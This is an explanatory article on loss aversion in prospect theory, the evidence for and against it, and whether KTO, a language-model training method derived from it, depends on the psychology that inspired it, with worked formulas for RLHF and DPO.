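# Loss Aversion and AI Training: Does a Method Need the Psychology That Inspired It?

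## What is loss aversion, and how did it enter AI training?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person may turn down a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails, because the possible loss matters more to them than the larger possible gain. Loss aversion is a central part of prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It became one of the best-known claims in behavioral economics, though since 2018 researchers have disputed how strong and how general the effect is. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used prospect theory to derive a method for training language models, which they named Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

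### The value function

Expected utility theory, the standard account before prospect theory, treats people as judging a gamble by the total wealth it would leave them with. In prospect theory people judge changes instead, counted as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. A value function turns each gain or loss into its felt value, and a separate function, probability weighting, captures the way people treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The value function has this form:

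$$
v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,|x|^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}
$$

Here x is the amount gained or lost. The exponent α sets the curvature. When α is below 1, each dollar matters less the farther it is from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. With α = 0.88, the first $100 of gain has a value of about 57.5 and the second $100 adds only about 48. The multiplier λ is the loss aversion coefficient, which sets how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain. At λ = 1 there is no loss aversion.

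The usual numbers come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), in which Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve separately to each of 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. The students received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions, so their choices did not affect their pay. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. Only six of the 64 problems could be used to estimate λ, because only those six contained mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. The other 58 involved gambles with only gains or only losses, and in those λ cancels out of the calculation.

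A worked example shows what the medians imply. Suppose a bet has even chances of losing $100 and of winning x, and leave probability weighting aside. The bet becomes acceptable when the value of the gain matches that of the loss:

$$
x^{0.88} = 2.25 \times 100^{0.88}, \qquad x = 100 \times 2.25^{1/0.88} \approx 251
$$

So the bet must offer about $251. This is more than $225 because of diminishing sensitivity, which makes the later dollars of the prize worth less than the earlier ones.

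The students asked for less than the formula predicts. Tversky and Kahneman report that the median student wanted $202 to risk $100 on an even bet, $61 to risk $25 and $280 to risk $150. Including their fitted probability weights in the formula widens the gap by raising the predicted prize for the $100 bet to about $274. The formula and the answers can differ because the median of 25 separately fitted coefficients need not reproduce the median answer to any one question. The 2.25 figure therefore depends on the fitting procedure as well as the students' choices. With the same exponent and no weighting, the $202 answer alone gives a λ of about 1.86, so "about two to one" describes the raw answers better than 2.25 does.

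### Risk aversion, framing and the endowment effect

Loss aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, *Prospect Theory*, gives the standard definition of risk aversion, which is preferring a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its expected value. A person can be risk-averse even when no loss is possible. The median student in the 1992 study valued an even chance of $100 or nothing at only $36, and λ does not affect that figure because neither outcome is a loss. In prospect theory, the low valuation comes from the curvature of the value function and from probability weighting.

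Tversky and Kahneman separated the two by adding money to every outcome of a gamble. They first asked students to compare an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with a second even bet that had a possible loss of $50. To find the second bet as attractive as the first, the median student wanted its prize raised by $62, about twice the extra $30 at risk. They then added $70 to the amounts in the problem, so that no loss was possible. The median student now wanted only $29 in compensation when the worse outcome was lowered by $30. The shift had a smaller effect in a pair of problems with larger amounts, where the compensation for lowering the worse outcome by $75 fell from $151 to $101. Most of the demand for two-for-one compensation therefore depended on the possibility of losing money.

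The KTO paper blurs this distinction. To illustrate loss aversion, Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a person who accepts a sure $60 over a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and $60 with 20% probability. Measured from zero, this gamble contains no loss. It also illustrates risk aversion poorly, since it never pays less than the sure amount. (The paper gives its expected value as $80, but it is $92.) *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a later paper with two of the same authors, has a better example: an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. On the 1992 medians, again without probability weighting, a person would give up this gamble for about $30, although its expected value is $60. With λ set to 1, the figure rises to $56, so loss aversion accounts for nearly all of the gap between $30 and $60.

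Framing effects are changes in people's choices that come from describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain program. When another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, most chose the gamble.

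The value function produces this reversal at any λ, so loss aversion is not needed to explain why preferences change when lives saved become lives lost. In the wording about deaths, both options consist entirely of losses, so λ multiplies both and does not affect which looks better. The gamble looks better because the value function is curved. 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. Framing still matters for loss aversion, because a description can move the reference point and so change which outcomes count as losses. But a person could show a strong framing effect without loss aversion, and Tversky and Kahneman list the two as separate phenomena.

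The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Someone who would pay $3 for a mug may refuse to sell it for less than $6. Loss aversion is the usual explanation. The owner counts giving up the mug as a loss, while the buyer counts receiving it as a gain. But sellers may also ask for more out of bargaining habit, or because they are unsure what the thing is worth. The method of asking matters too, even for gambles. Tversky and Kahneman note that people's minimum selling prices for a gamble generally exceed the cash values that researchers infer from their choices. An endowment effect therefore supports loss aversion only to the extent that a study rules out these other causes.

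### How feedback trains a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole output, given a prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. They then train it on prompts paired with suitable responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model can follow instructions, but it has learned only by imitating examples. Training on feedback adds judgments about which outputs are good or bad.

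Some of those judgments come from a rater who sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Others rate a single output, as when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Pairs give a direct comparison, but they are scarcer and cost more to collect. A company with a deployed product may already have many single judgments.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established procedure, developers use raters' choices between pairs of outputs to train a second network, the reward model, which scores each output. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the statistical assumption that usually links scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers one output depends only on the difference between the two scores. Outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred,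 and an output that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

A model trained only to maximize its score can drift into text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and penalize the model in training for moving away from it. Comparing the two models also shows what training has changed. The implied reward of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. If training doubles an answer's probability, the implied reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and if training halves it, the implied reward is −0.69. The two models are identical at the start, so every implied reward is zero.

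Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about the RLHF objective. If r(x, y) is the reward for output y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, then the best possible model π* satisfies

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)
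$$

The term Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two outputs for the same prompt share it, and in the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between their rewards matters, so it cancels. What remains is the implied reward multiplied by β. The language model can thus stand in for the reward model, and training comes down to making one number small:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
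$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- 𝓛 is the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. It has nothing to do with a loss of money.
- 𝔼 is an average over the dataset 𝓓, whose entries each contain a prompt x, a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l (w for "win", l for "lose").
- π_θ is the model in training, with θ for its adjustable parameters, and π_ref is the reference model. The ratio q(y) compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same output y, and its logarithm is the implied reward.
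- β is a positive number, often around 0.1. In the underlying objective, a larger β penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

At the start both ratios equal 1, the expression inside σ is zero, and the training loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1, the expression inside σ rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, it can also fall while the preferred output becomes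 less probable, provided the probability of the rejected output falls by a larger factor.

DPO made training on feedback much simpler. Liu and colleagues name DPO and KTO as the most popular methods that learn from a fixed set of outputs. Methods that sample fresh outputs during training can reach better results, but they need more computing and time.

### Where the psychology comes in

DPO's derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model as its only assumption about human choice, with no mention of gains, losses or Kahneman and Tversky. KTO learns from single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. It scores each one with a curve adapted from the value function, treating the implied reward much as prospect theory treats a sum of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the stronger claim that training this way directly maximizes the human utility of the model's outputs, and they call two of KTO's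 settings loss aversion.

Other papers repeat this account when they discuss the method. Raheja and Pochhi list prospect theory as KTO's model of preference and Bradley-Terry as DPO's, and they say the asymmetry in KTO's training loss reflects loss aversion. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) extends the approach from language models to continuous control problems, such as steering a robot, and also introduces it by explaining that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

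KTO also had a more practical appeal. *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh's announcement of the method for the company Contextual AI, opened with the pitch that KTO made training on a company's own data easier and cheaper. Because KTO trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it could do this whether or not people are loss-averse.

The value function depends heavily on the size of λ. In the meta-analyses that the blog Healthcare Economist summarizes, the average λ ranges from 1.31 to 1.955. With the exponent left at 0.88, these values lower the prize that makes a $100 risk acceptable from $251 to between $136 and $214. If loss aversion is weaker or less general than Tversky and Kahneman thought, does anything about KTO change too?

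## What was the original evidence, and why do critics doubt it?

Kahneman and Tversky supported most of prospect theory with their own experiments in 1979, but for loss aversion they relied on earlier work. In one of their problems, 80% of 95 participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts became losses, 92% preferred the gamble to the sure loss. That reversal, like the one in the disease problem, comes from the curve of the value function and does not involve λ.

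Kahneman and Tversky wrote that most people find an even bet to win or lose the same sum "distinctly unattractive". Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, explain that the two treated this as an established fact, citing a 1974 paper by Galanter and Pliner and a 1979 paper by Fishburn and Kochenberger. Eldad Yechiam, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, reread both papers in 2018 and concluded that Kahneman and Tversky had over-interpreted them. Kahneman and Tversky's own experiment, with 25 graduate students, came in 1992. In Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Kahneman said loss aversion had started as an intuition that he and Tversky thought almost too obvious to state.

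It takes one step to get from refused bets to the value function. Someone who turns down an even bet to win or lose x must value the bet at less than nothing. If both outcomes carry the same probability weight, then

$$
v(x) + v(-x) < 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -v(-x) > v(x)
$$

But people can refuse such bets under expected utility theory too. Lejarraga and Hertwig give the example of a man with €1,000 whose utility is the square root of his wealth. Losing €100 costs him 1.62 units of utility and gaining €100 adds 1.54, so the loss counts about 1.05 times as much as the gain. He would refuse an even bet at €100 a side but accept if the prize rose to about €105. The median student in 1992 wanted $202. Refused bets therefore support loss aversion only when people ask for far more than ordinary risk aversion would explain. Tversky and Kahneman made this argument, calling the asymmetry "far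 too extreme" for explanations based on wealth. The argument works best when the stakes are small compared with what a person owns, because if the man had only €100, the same loss would count 2.4 times as much as the gain even without loss aversion.

### Inertia as a rival explanation

By 1992 loss aversion also had support from choices without risk. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave university mugs to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and asked the owners for a selling price and the others for a buying price. According to Undark, the owners wanted more than $5 on average and the others offered about half that. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) also used loss aversion to explain status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. It describes an economist who bought wine at $10 a bottle and, when the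 price reached $200, would neither sell his bottles nor buy more.

David Gal ran the mug experiment as a graduate student at Stanford in 2003 and got the usual gap in prices. He also noticed that most participants did not seem to care much about the mugs. Gal (2006), in *A Psychological Law of Inertia and the Illusion of Loss Aversion*, pointed out that the endowment effect, status quo bias and the refusal of even bets all involve an option to do nothing, as well as a possible loss. An owner who does nothing keeps the mug, a buyer who does nothing keeps the money, and a person who does nothing about a bet turns it down. Gal proposed that people leave things as they are unless they have a motive to change them, and called this tendency inertia.

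Gal's second premise is that preferences are vague. If people knew exactly what everything was worth to them, ties would be rare and inertia would matter little. But a person may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7. As a buyer, they pay no more than $3, because above that the mug is no longer clearly better than the money. As a seller, they hold out for $7. The prices differ even though the mug is worth the same to the person in both roles. The same reasoning applies to bets. Someone may decline an equal chance of losing $100 or winning $150 because they have no clear sense that the bet would leave them better off.

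To show that inertia can operate without any loss, Gal asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being offered a quarter from the other city. More than 85% chose to keep the coin they had. Loss aversion does not explain this, since Kahneman had said that people should not feel a loss when they exchange five $1 bills for a $5 bill. In *The Case Against Loss Aversion*, Collins (2019) finds the experiment unconvincing because even a trivial swap takes some effort. Gal's paper also describes a study in which most people traded identical items when the experimenter paid them a nickel to do so.

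The nickel also shows how much Gal's account depends on vague preferences. If five cents overcomes inertia for coins, inertia alone cannot produce a gap of several dollars for mugs. The range of indifference must be several dollars wide, and Gal infers that width from the gap between buying and selling prices, which is what he wants to explain. An earlier study had tried to measure the vagueness separately by asking people for the most they would definitely pay and the least they would definitely refuse to pay, with similar questions for selling. The whole range of buying prices tended to fall well below the whole range of selling prices. Gal replied that these questions measured only the blurred edges of the indifference range. He may be right, but his account is then open to his own complaint about loss aversion, that researchers infer it from the endowment effect and then use it to explain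 the endowment effect.

### Paying to keep a mug

A better test changes the question so that owners also have to act. Gal and Derek Rucker, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, did this in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017), which the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published in 2018 with two replies. They replaced the request for a selling price with a warning that owners would lose the item unless they paid to keep it.

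The table illustrates what each account predicts. The loss aversion column assumes that λ is 2 and that a mug is worth $4 as a gain, and leaves out diminishing sensitivity. The inertia column uses Gal's range of $3 to $7.

| Question | Loss aversion | Inertia |
|---|---|---|
| How much would you need to be paid to sell your mug? | $8 | $7 |
| How much would you pay to buy a mug? | $2 | $3 |
| How much would you pay to keep your mug? | $4 | $3 |

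Suppose loss aversion makes losses count double (λ = 2). Someone selling a $4 mug would then ask for $8. A buyer would pay at most $2, because the money counts as a loss. An owner who must pay to keep the mug would pay up to $4, because losing the mug and losing the money both count double. People may not count money spent on a purchase as a loss, in which case the buyer would pay up to $4 and the owner up to $8. On either assumption, owners should pay λ times as much to keep a mug as buyers pay to get one. If the cause is inertia instead, the two amounts should be equal, because both people have to act to end up with a mug.

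Undark reports that when Gal and Rucker ran the mug version, people valued the mug similarly whether or not they already had it. Collins describes the pair's similar findings for other things. People would pay about as much to keep their fiber-optic internet as to get it, and would drive about as far to fetch a notebook they had left behind as to pick up a new one. Follow-up questions showed that most participants saw these choices in terms of losses and gains. The weakness, as Collins points out, is that the internet and notebook choices were hypothetical, so nobody owned anything or stood to lose it.

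Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020), in *The Endowment Effect*, ran a similar comparison with real objects. Some participants learned that a pen was theirs and used it for a dull task, while others did the task with a pencil and were told not to touch the pen. Owners would pay about as much to keep the pen as the others would pay to buy it, but owners asked to sell it wanted much more. The researchers found no evidence of loss aversion here, and they attributed the higher selling prices to strategic pricing, as in a negotiation, rather than to inertia. However, owners who must pay to keep an object have no reason to bargain as sellers and can't keep it by doing nothing, so the result counts against loss aversion without showing whether strategic pricing or inertia is the right explanation.

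Gal and Rucker also tested inertia without prices. They gave people a pen or a chocolate bar. When asked whether they wanted to exchange it, people tended to keep what they had, which is the usual endowment effect. But when everyone had to actively choose between keeping the item and swapping it, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins finds this the more convincing of their experiments.

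Defenders of loss aversion can answer all of these results by appealing to the reference point. A person who hears that they must pay to keep a pen, or must choose between a pen and a chocolate bar, may stop thinking of the pen as theirs. Giving it up would then not count as a loss, and prospect theory would predict no gap. This could be true, but Collins calls such after-the-fact stories about reference points one of the theory's least satisfactory elements. Without an independent measure of the reference point, defenders could make almost any result fit the theory.

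If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, more loss-averse people should show a larger endowment effect. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested this with 4,000 US adults, using lottery tickets and real payments. They found the usual gap between buying and selling prices, but its size had little relation to how loss-averse people were. This result is hard to reconcile with the 1991 explanation, at least for lotteries.

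### Bets with no default

Gal made the same change to bets. He asked 133 undergraduates to divide an imaginary $100 between a safe investment that paid 3% and a risky one with even odds of doubling the money or losing it. Neither option was the default. About 23% put everything into the risky investment, 55% split the money and 23% put everything into the safe one. Later in the session, the same students named the prize they would need to accept an even chance of losing $100. Fewer than 2% would take the bet for a $100 prize, and the median answer was $500.

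The contrast is large, but the investment task is a poor measure of λ. The safe option had the higher expected return, so even someone who weighted gains and losses equally would have put all the money there. The students' choices therefore suggest a taste for gambling with imaginary money, or a habit of spreading investments, and either could hide some loss aversion. However, Gal found that the students who demanded the largest prizes for the single bet put 64% of their money into the safe investment, compared with 46% for the rest, which suggests that the two tasks partly measured the same attitude to risk.

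The $500 answer is also hard to explain with a fixed coefficient, because the calculation that gave a λ of 1.86 for the 1992 students gives about 4.1 here. It is no easier to explain with inertia, since the range of indifference would have to extend up to a prize five times the possible loss.

Other experiments make a cleaner comparison by having people choose between a bet and getting nothing for sure. Gal and Rucker cite a 2008 experiment in which Ido Erev and colleagues offered either 0 points for sure or an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 points, which were later converted to money. The two options have the same expected value, so a loss-averse person should take the zero, but 52% took the bet. Gal and Rucker twice asked people online to imagine the same choice with $15 at stake, and both times slightly more people preferred the bet.

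They also asked people to rate how strongly they would feel about gains and losses on a scale from −5 to +5. On average, participants expected gaining a mug to change their feelings by 2.71 points and losing one by 1.38. Kahneman and three colleagues had argued in 2010 that separate ratings are misleading, because people may use the scale differently for gains and for losses. When they asked instead whether losing $50 or gaining $50 would have the greater impact, most people chose the loss. But both questions were about feelings, and people could dread losses more and still weigh gains and losses equally when they decide, so neither result settles the size of λ.

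### What the replies conceded

Both replies in the journal accepted part of the criticism. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their broader message worthwhile. They agreed that loss aversion is less firmly established and less universal than people usually think. They did not accept that the pay-to-keep studies showed an endowment effect without loss aversion. They also thought that Gal and Rucker had played down the best evidence for loss aversion, which is people's reluctance to take risky bets with a very favorable expected value. This objection has force because inertia easily explains why someone would pass up a bet with no average gain, but less easily explains why they would pass up one with a large average gain, which should motivate them to act.

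Higgins and Liberman (2018) conceded more in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*. They agreed that the evidence was weaker than its reputation and that loss aversion was not universal, and they described cases in which people are more sensitive to positive outcomes than to negative ones. They kept the more general idea that people judge outcomes against reference points, but added that the status quo is not always neutral and that people can use other reference points and may use several at once. If so, an experimenter cannot assume that zero dollars divides gains from losses for every participant.

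Gal went further in Scientific American. In *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, he wrote that people have no general bias toward avoiding losses more vigorously than they pursue gains. His experiments show that several famous findings have other possible causes, and that some weaken or disappear when doing nothing has no advantage, but they do not support a conclusion that broad. To rule out loss aversion everywhere, he would also have to explain the cases Simonson and Kivetz raised. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) pointed to a way to test competing theories. Those that trace loss aversion to emotion, status quo bias or feelings of ownership make different predictions about what should strengthen or weaken it.

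### Loss aversion without losses

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, raised a different doubt. He asked whether people who appear loss-averse really dislike losses or are making mistakes because gambles are hard to value. He described each lottery as 100 boxes containing money and paid participants in one of two ways. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. The other version, which he called a deterministic mirror, looked the same but involved no risk because it paid the average of all 100 boxes.

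Two of the twelve tasks measured loss aversion. In one, participants chose between $0 and a set of boxes, half holding a $10 loss and half holding a prize that rose in steps of $2. With a $16 prize, the lottery version is a bet that a loss-averse person might refuse. The mirror version pays (16 − 10)/2, or $3, for certain, so anyone who prefers $0 gives up $3. Oprea found that participants held out for larger prizes in the mirrors too. People who looked more loss-averse with lotteries also tended to look more so with mirrors. The study had 673 participants, 184 in the main experiment and the rest in an earlier run and in variants with easier arithmetic, higher stakes or a different way of asking for values.

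Oprea concluded that much of what researchers call loss aversion comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value, and so reveals little about people's tastes. This would matter for KTO in particular, because Ethayarajh and colleagues say it maximizes human utility. A value function fitted to choices affected by that difficulty would reflect people's mistakes as well as what they want.

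Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalyzed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing design. They found that 75% of participants made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from these participants. Participants also valued a clearly better option below a worse one (a violation of dominance) 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies.

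Confusion could easily look like loss aversion. Suppose a list offers prizes from $0 to $40 against a loss of $10, and people who do not understand the task pick rows at random. Their average pick would be $20, which looks like a λ of about 2 even though they have expressed no preference. Random answers would distort mirrors and lotteries in the same way, so the results for the two would match even if complexity played no role.

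Oprea replied that some of the criticisms addressed claims he had not made. He also objected to his critics' reliance on medians, which he considered unstable and unrepresentative of people's overall tendencies in these data. Simonsohn (2025) defended the medians in *"Complexity" 2*, a post on the blog Data Colada. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied that he had rejected prospect theory. He accepts it as a description of what people choose and is questioning why they choose it.

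Three-quarters of the participants failed a comprehension check, so the experiment is weak evidence that complexity explains most loss aversion. Even if the finding holds up, people could make mistakes with riskless mirrors and also dislike losses in real gambles. But a high measured λ would not be enough to show that they dislike losses, and researchers would need a comparison without risk to distinguish that dislike from mistakes.

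### Which version of the claim is in trouble

Few people now defend loss aversion as a universal law. Lejarraga and Hertwig cite a review by Yechiam and Guy Hochman in which only four of 24 studies of even bets found loss-averse choices. Kahneman told Undark that it was "not a law of human nature" that must appear in every context. He also said that every experiment that failed to find it had an explanation, and that the idea was probably not falsifiable. If every failure can be explained, no particular experiment can count strongly in favor of loss aversion.

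Inertia, strategic pricing and complexity all cast doubt on a narrower claim, that people have a separate psychological mechanism that makes losses weigh more in their choices. The endowment effect is no longer strong evidence for such a mechanism. The decision researcher Eric Johnson told Undark that giving up loss aversion would leave a "zoo of partial explanations", and simplicity is a fair reason to prefer one cause to several. But if the different effects had a single cause, they should rise and fall together, and Chapman and colleagues found little sign of that. Still, there is good evidence that people pay more attention to losses before they choose. In an experiment that Lejarraga and Hertwig describe, 94% of 166 participants spent longer looking at information about losses than about gains, yet only about 40% were loss-averse in their choices. The mechanism may therefore act on attention,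 and lead to loss aversion in only some people.

In 2021, Kahneman defended loss aversion by saying that it helps make sense of many phenomena: "That doesn't mean that loss aversion's true. It means that it's useful." Most of the critics accept that loss aversion appears under certain conditions, and such a tendency could be useful in this way. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the Descriptive Value of Loss Aversion in Decisions under Risk*, had already identified six features of experiments that make loss-averse choices more likely. One is presenting the safe option as the status quo, as Gal's inertia account would predict. Another is using large numbers for the payoffs, which inertia does not obviously explain.

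## Does loss aversion depend on the size and range of the stakes?

Another of the six features that Ert and Erev identified is high stakes. Prospect theory makes no exception for small ones. Leaving probability weighting aside, its value function gives an even bet to win or lose x a value of

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\alpha} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^{\alpha} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - 1)\,x^{\alpha}
$$

When λ is above 1, this is negative for every x. With the 1992 medians, an even bet for $6 has a value of about −3, and one for $100 about −36. A loss-averse person should refuse both, and refuse the larger one more firmly.

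Small bets also help separate loss aversion from ordinary risk aversion. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, cite a demonstration by the economist Matthew Rabin. A person who maximizes expected utility and always turns down an even bet to lose $10 or win $11 must also turn down an even bet to lose $100, however large the prize. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the curvature of utility for wealth cannot explain why people refuse small bets. If people refuse only large bets, this argument for loss aversion does not apply.

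A separate criticism is that λ depends on which other amounts people see during the experiment. This would cast doubt on measurements of λ, including those at high stakes, whereas an effect of stake size would limit where loss aversion applies.

### Do people refuse small bets?

*When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses* (Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2007) reported three experiments in which small gains outweighed small losses. The researchers had people rate the pleasantness of finding or losing a sum of money, and asked how much they would risk on an imaginary coin toss. They proposed that people are motivated to feel good, and that a small loss is easier to explain away than a large one. Kahneman's objection to separate ratings of gains and losses applies to the pleasantness ratings but not to the coin toss.

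Ert and Erev tested the effect of stakes on 46 students, using real money. When the alternative was no gain or loss, 48% took an even bet to win or lose 10 shekels (about $2.70), but only 22% took one for 100 shekels. Higher stakes also made the students more cautious when they could not lose money. When they chose between 10 shekels for sure and an even chance of 20 shekels or nothing, 43% gambled, compared with 26% when the amounts were ten times as large. Much of the caution at high stakes may therefore be ordinary risk aversion rather than loss aversion.

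The currency unit also made a difference. In another experiment, 53% of students agreed to play an even bet for 10 shekels, but only 32% agreed when Ert and Erev wrote the same amount as 1,000 agoras (an agora is a hundredth of a shekel). The difference nearly disappeared when students chose between the bet and a sure zero instead of deciding whether to play.

The largest body of evidence on the other side comes from *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), which covers five samples with 17,720 participants in total. The lottery task began with a coin toss to win €6 or lose €2, and the loss then rose by €1 at a time to €7. λ was the gain divided by the smallest loss a person refused, so someone who accepted a €3 loss but refused a €4 loss had a λ of 6/4, or 1.5. The average λ was above 1 in all the studies of risky choices and above 2.25 in most. People with more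 knowledge and experience of the subject of a decision were less loss-averse, which Mrkva and colleagues took as a sign that people construct their preferences as they decide.

Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the format of these lists had produced the loss aversion. Most of the losses were smaller than the gain, they appeared in increasing order, and refusing a bet meant keeping the status quo. An investment version offered bets with a gain of $100 and a loss of $10, $25, $50 or $100. Someone who refuses all four bets has a λ of at least 10, while someone who weights gains and losses equally has to accept nearly all of them. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that random answers to this list would give an average λ of 3.47.

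They first repeated the original tasks online with 400 people and got the original result. Only 23% accepted the even bet for $6, and the average λ was 1.46 for the lotteries and 2.38 for the investments. Shuffling the order of the lotteries lowered their λ from 1.59 to 1.32. In five further studies with 2,001 participants, they also balanced the amounts, for example by setting a $6 gain against losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8. About half now took the even bet for imaginary money, and the average λ in the first of these studies was 0.92. Loss aversion appeared only as the amounts grew. The average λ was 1.16 for losses of around $40 and 1.54 for losses of around $100.

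The original list also gave a different result when it began with the even bet. In the shuffled version, 53% of the people who saw the $6 bet first took it. They had not yet seen the more attractive bets that made it look poor by comparison.

In the study with real money, 69% took the even bet for $6 but only 44% took the bet when the possible loss was $7. A single dollar mattered to them, so they were probably not answering almost at random, which is how a defender of loss aversion could explain shares close to 50% when little is at stake. However, they were playing with $8 that the researchers had just given them, and people may care less about losing a gift. Ert and Erev tried to avoid this problem by also paying students for work in an unrelated experiment, so that any losses would come out of money they had earned. Even then, 58% preferred an even bet for 20 shekels to one for 10.

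Zeif and Yechiam point out that expected utility theory could explain why caution grows with the stakes. But a λ of 1.54 means people will risk only about $65 to win $100. Someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth would be that cautious only if they owned about $100. People's incomes also did not predict their λ as this explanation requires. Ordinary risk aversion therefore explains refusals at $100 poorly, and loss aversion remains a plausible explanation.

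The last of the five studies added a buying and selling task. The same people who showed no loss aversion with the $6 lotteries wanted 4.28 experimental dollars to sell a lottery ticket but would pay only 2.47 to buy one. The correlation between this gap, known as the endowment effect, and λ was 0.16, compared with 0.55 in Mrkva and colleagues' data. Zeif and Yechiam concede that noisy measurements could have weakened the correlation, but noise in individual answers does not explain why the average endowment effect was large when the average λ was 0.91.

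### Studies that find loss aversion at low stakes

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, object to inferring loss aversion from 50-50 bets. The 1992 version of prospect theory allows people to weight probabilities differently for gains and for losses. Suppose a 50% chance has a weight of 0.5 when it leads to a gain and 0.4 when it leads to a loss. Someone who is indifferent to taking a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount then has a λ of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, although the choice suggests no loss aversion.

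Their method cancels these weights out. In the low-stakes version it works as follows:

1. Find the loss L that makes an even chance of winning €10 or losing L exactly as good as nothing.
2. Find the sure gain that is as good as an even chance of €10 or nothing.
3. Find the sure loss that is as bad as an even chance of losing L or nothing.

The weighted values of the €10 gain and the loss L balance in step 1, so the values of the sure amounts from steps 2 and 3 must balance too. Dividing the sure gain by the sure loss gives λ. If a person answered €4 and €3, λ would be about 1.33.

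Bleichrodt and L'Haridon analyzed the answers of 242 students in Rotterdam, about half of whom saw amounts 200 times as large as the others did. The median λ was 1.24 at low stakes and 1.35 at high stakes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fitting a line to the median answers gave estimates of 1.41 and 1.68, and that difference was significant. On either calculation, the students were loss-averse at low stakes, but much less so than a λ of 2.25 implies.

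Probability weighting cannot explain why this study's results differ from the others, because people's raw choices differ too. The table shows the share of people who accepted a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount.

| Study | Amount won or lost | Money | Took the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeif and Yechiam, balanced lists | $6 | Imaginary | 51–52% |
| | $6 | Real | 69% |
| | $10 | Imaginary | 64% |
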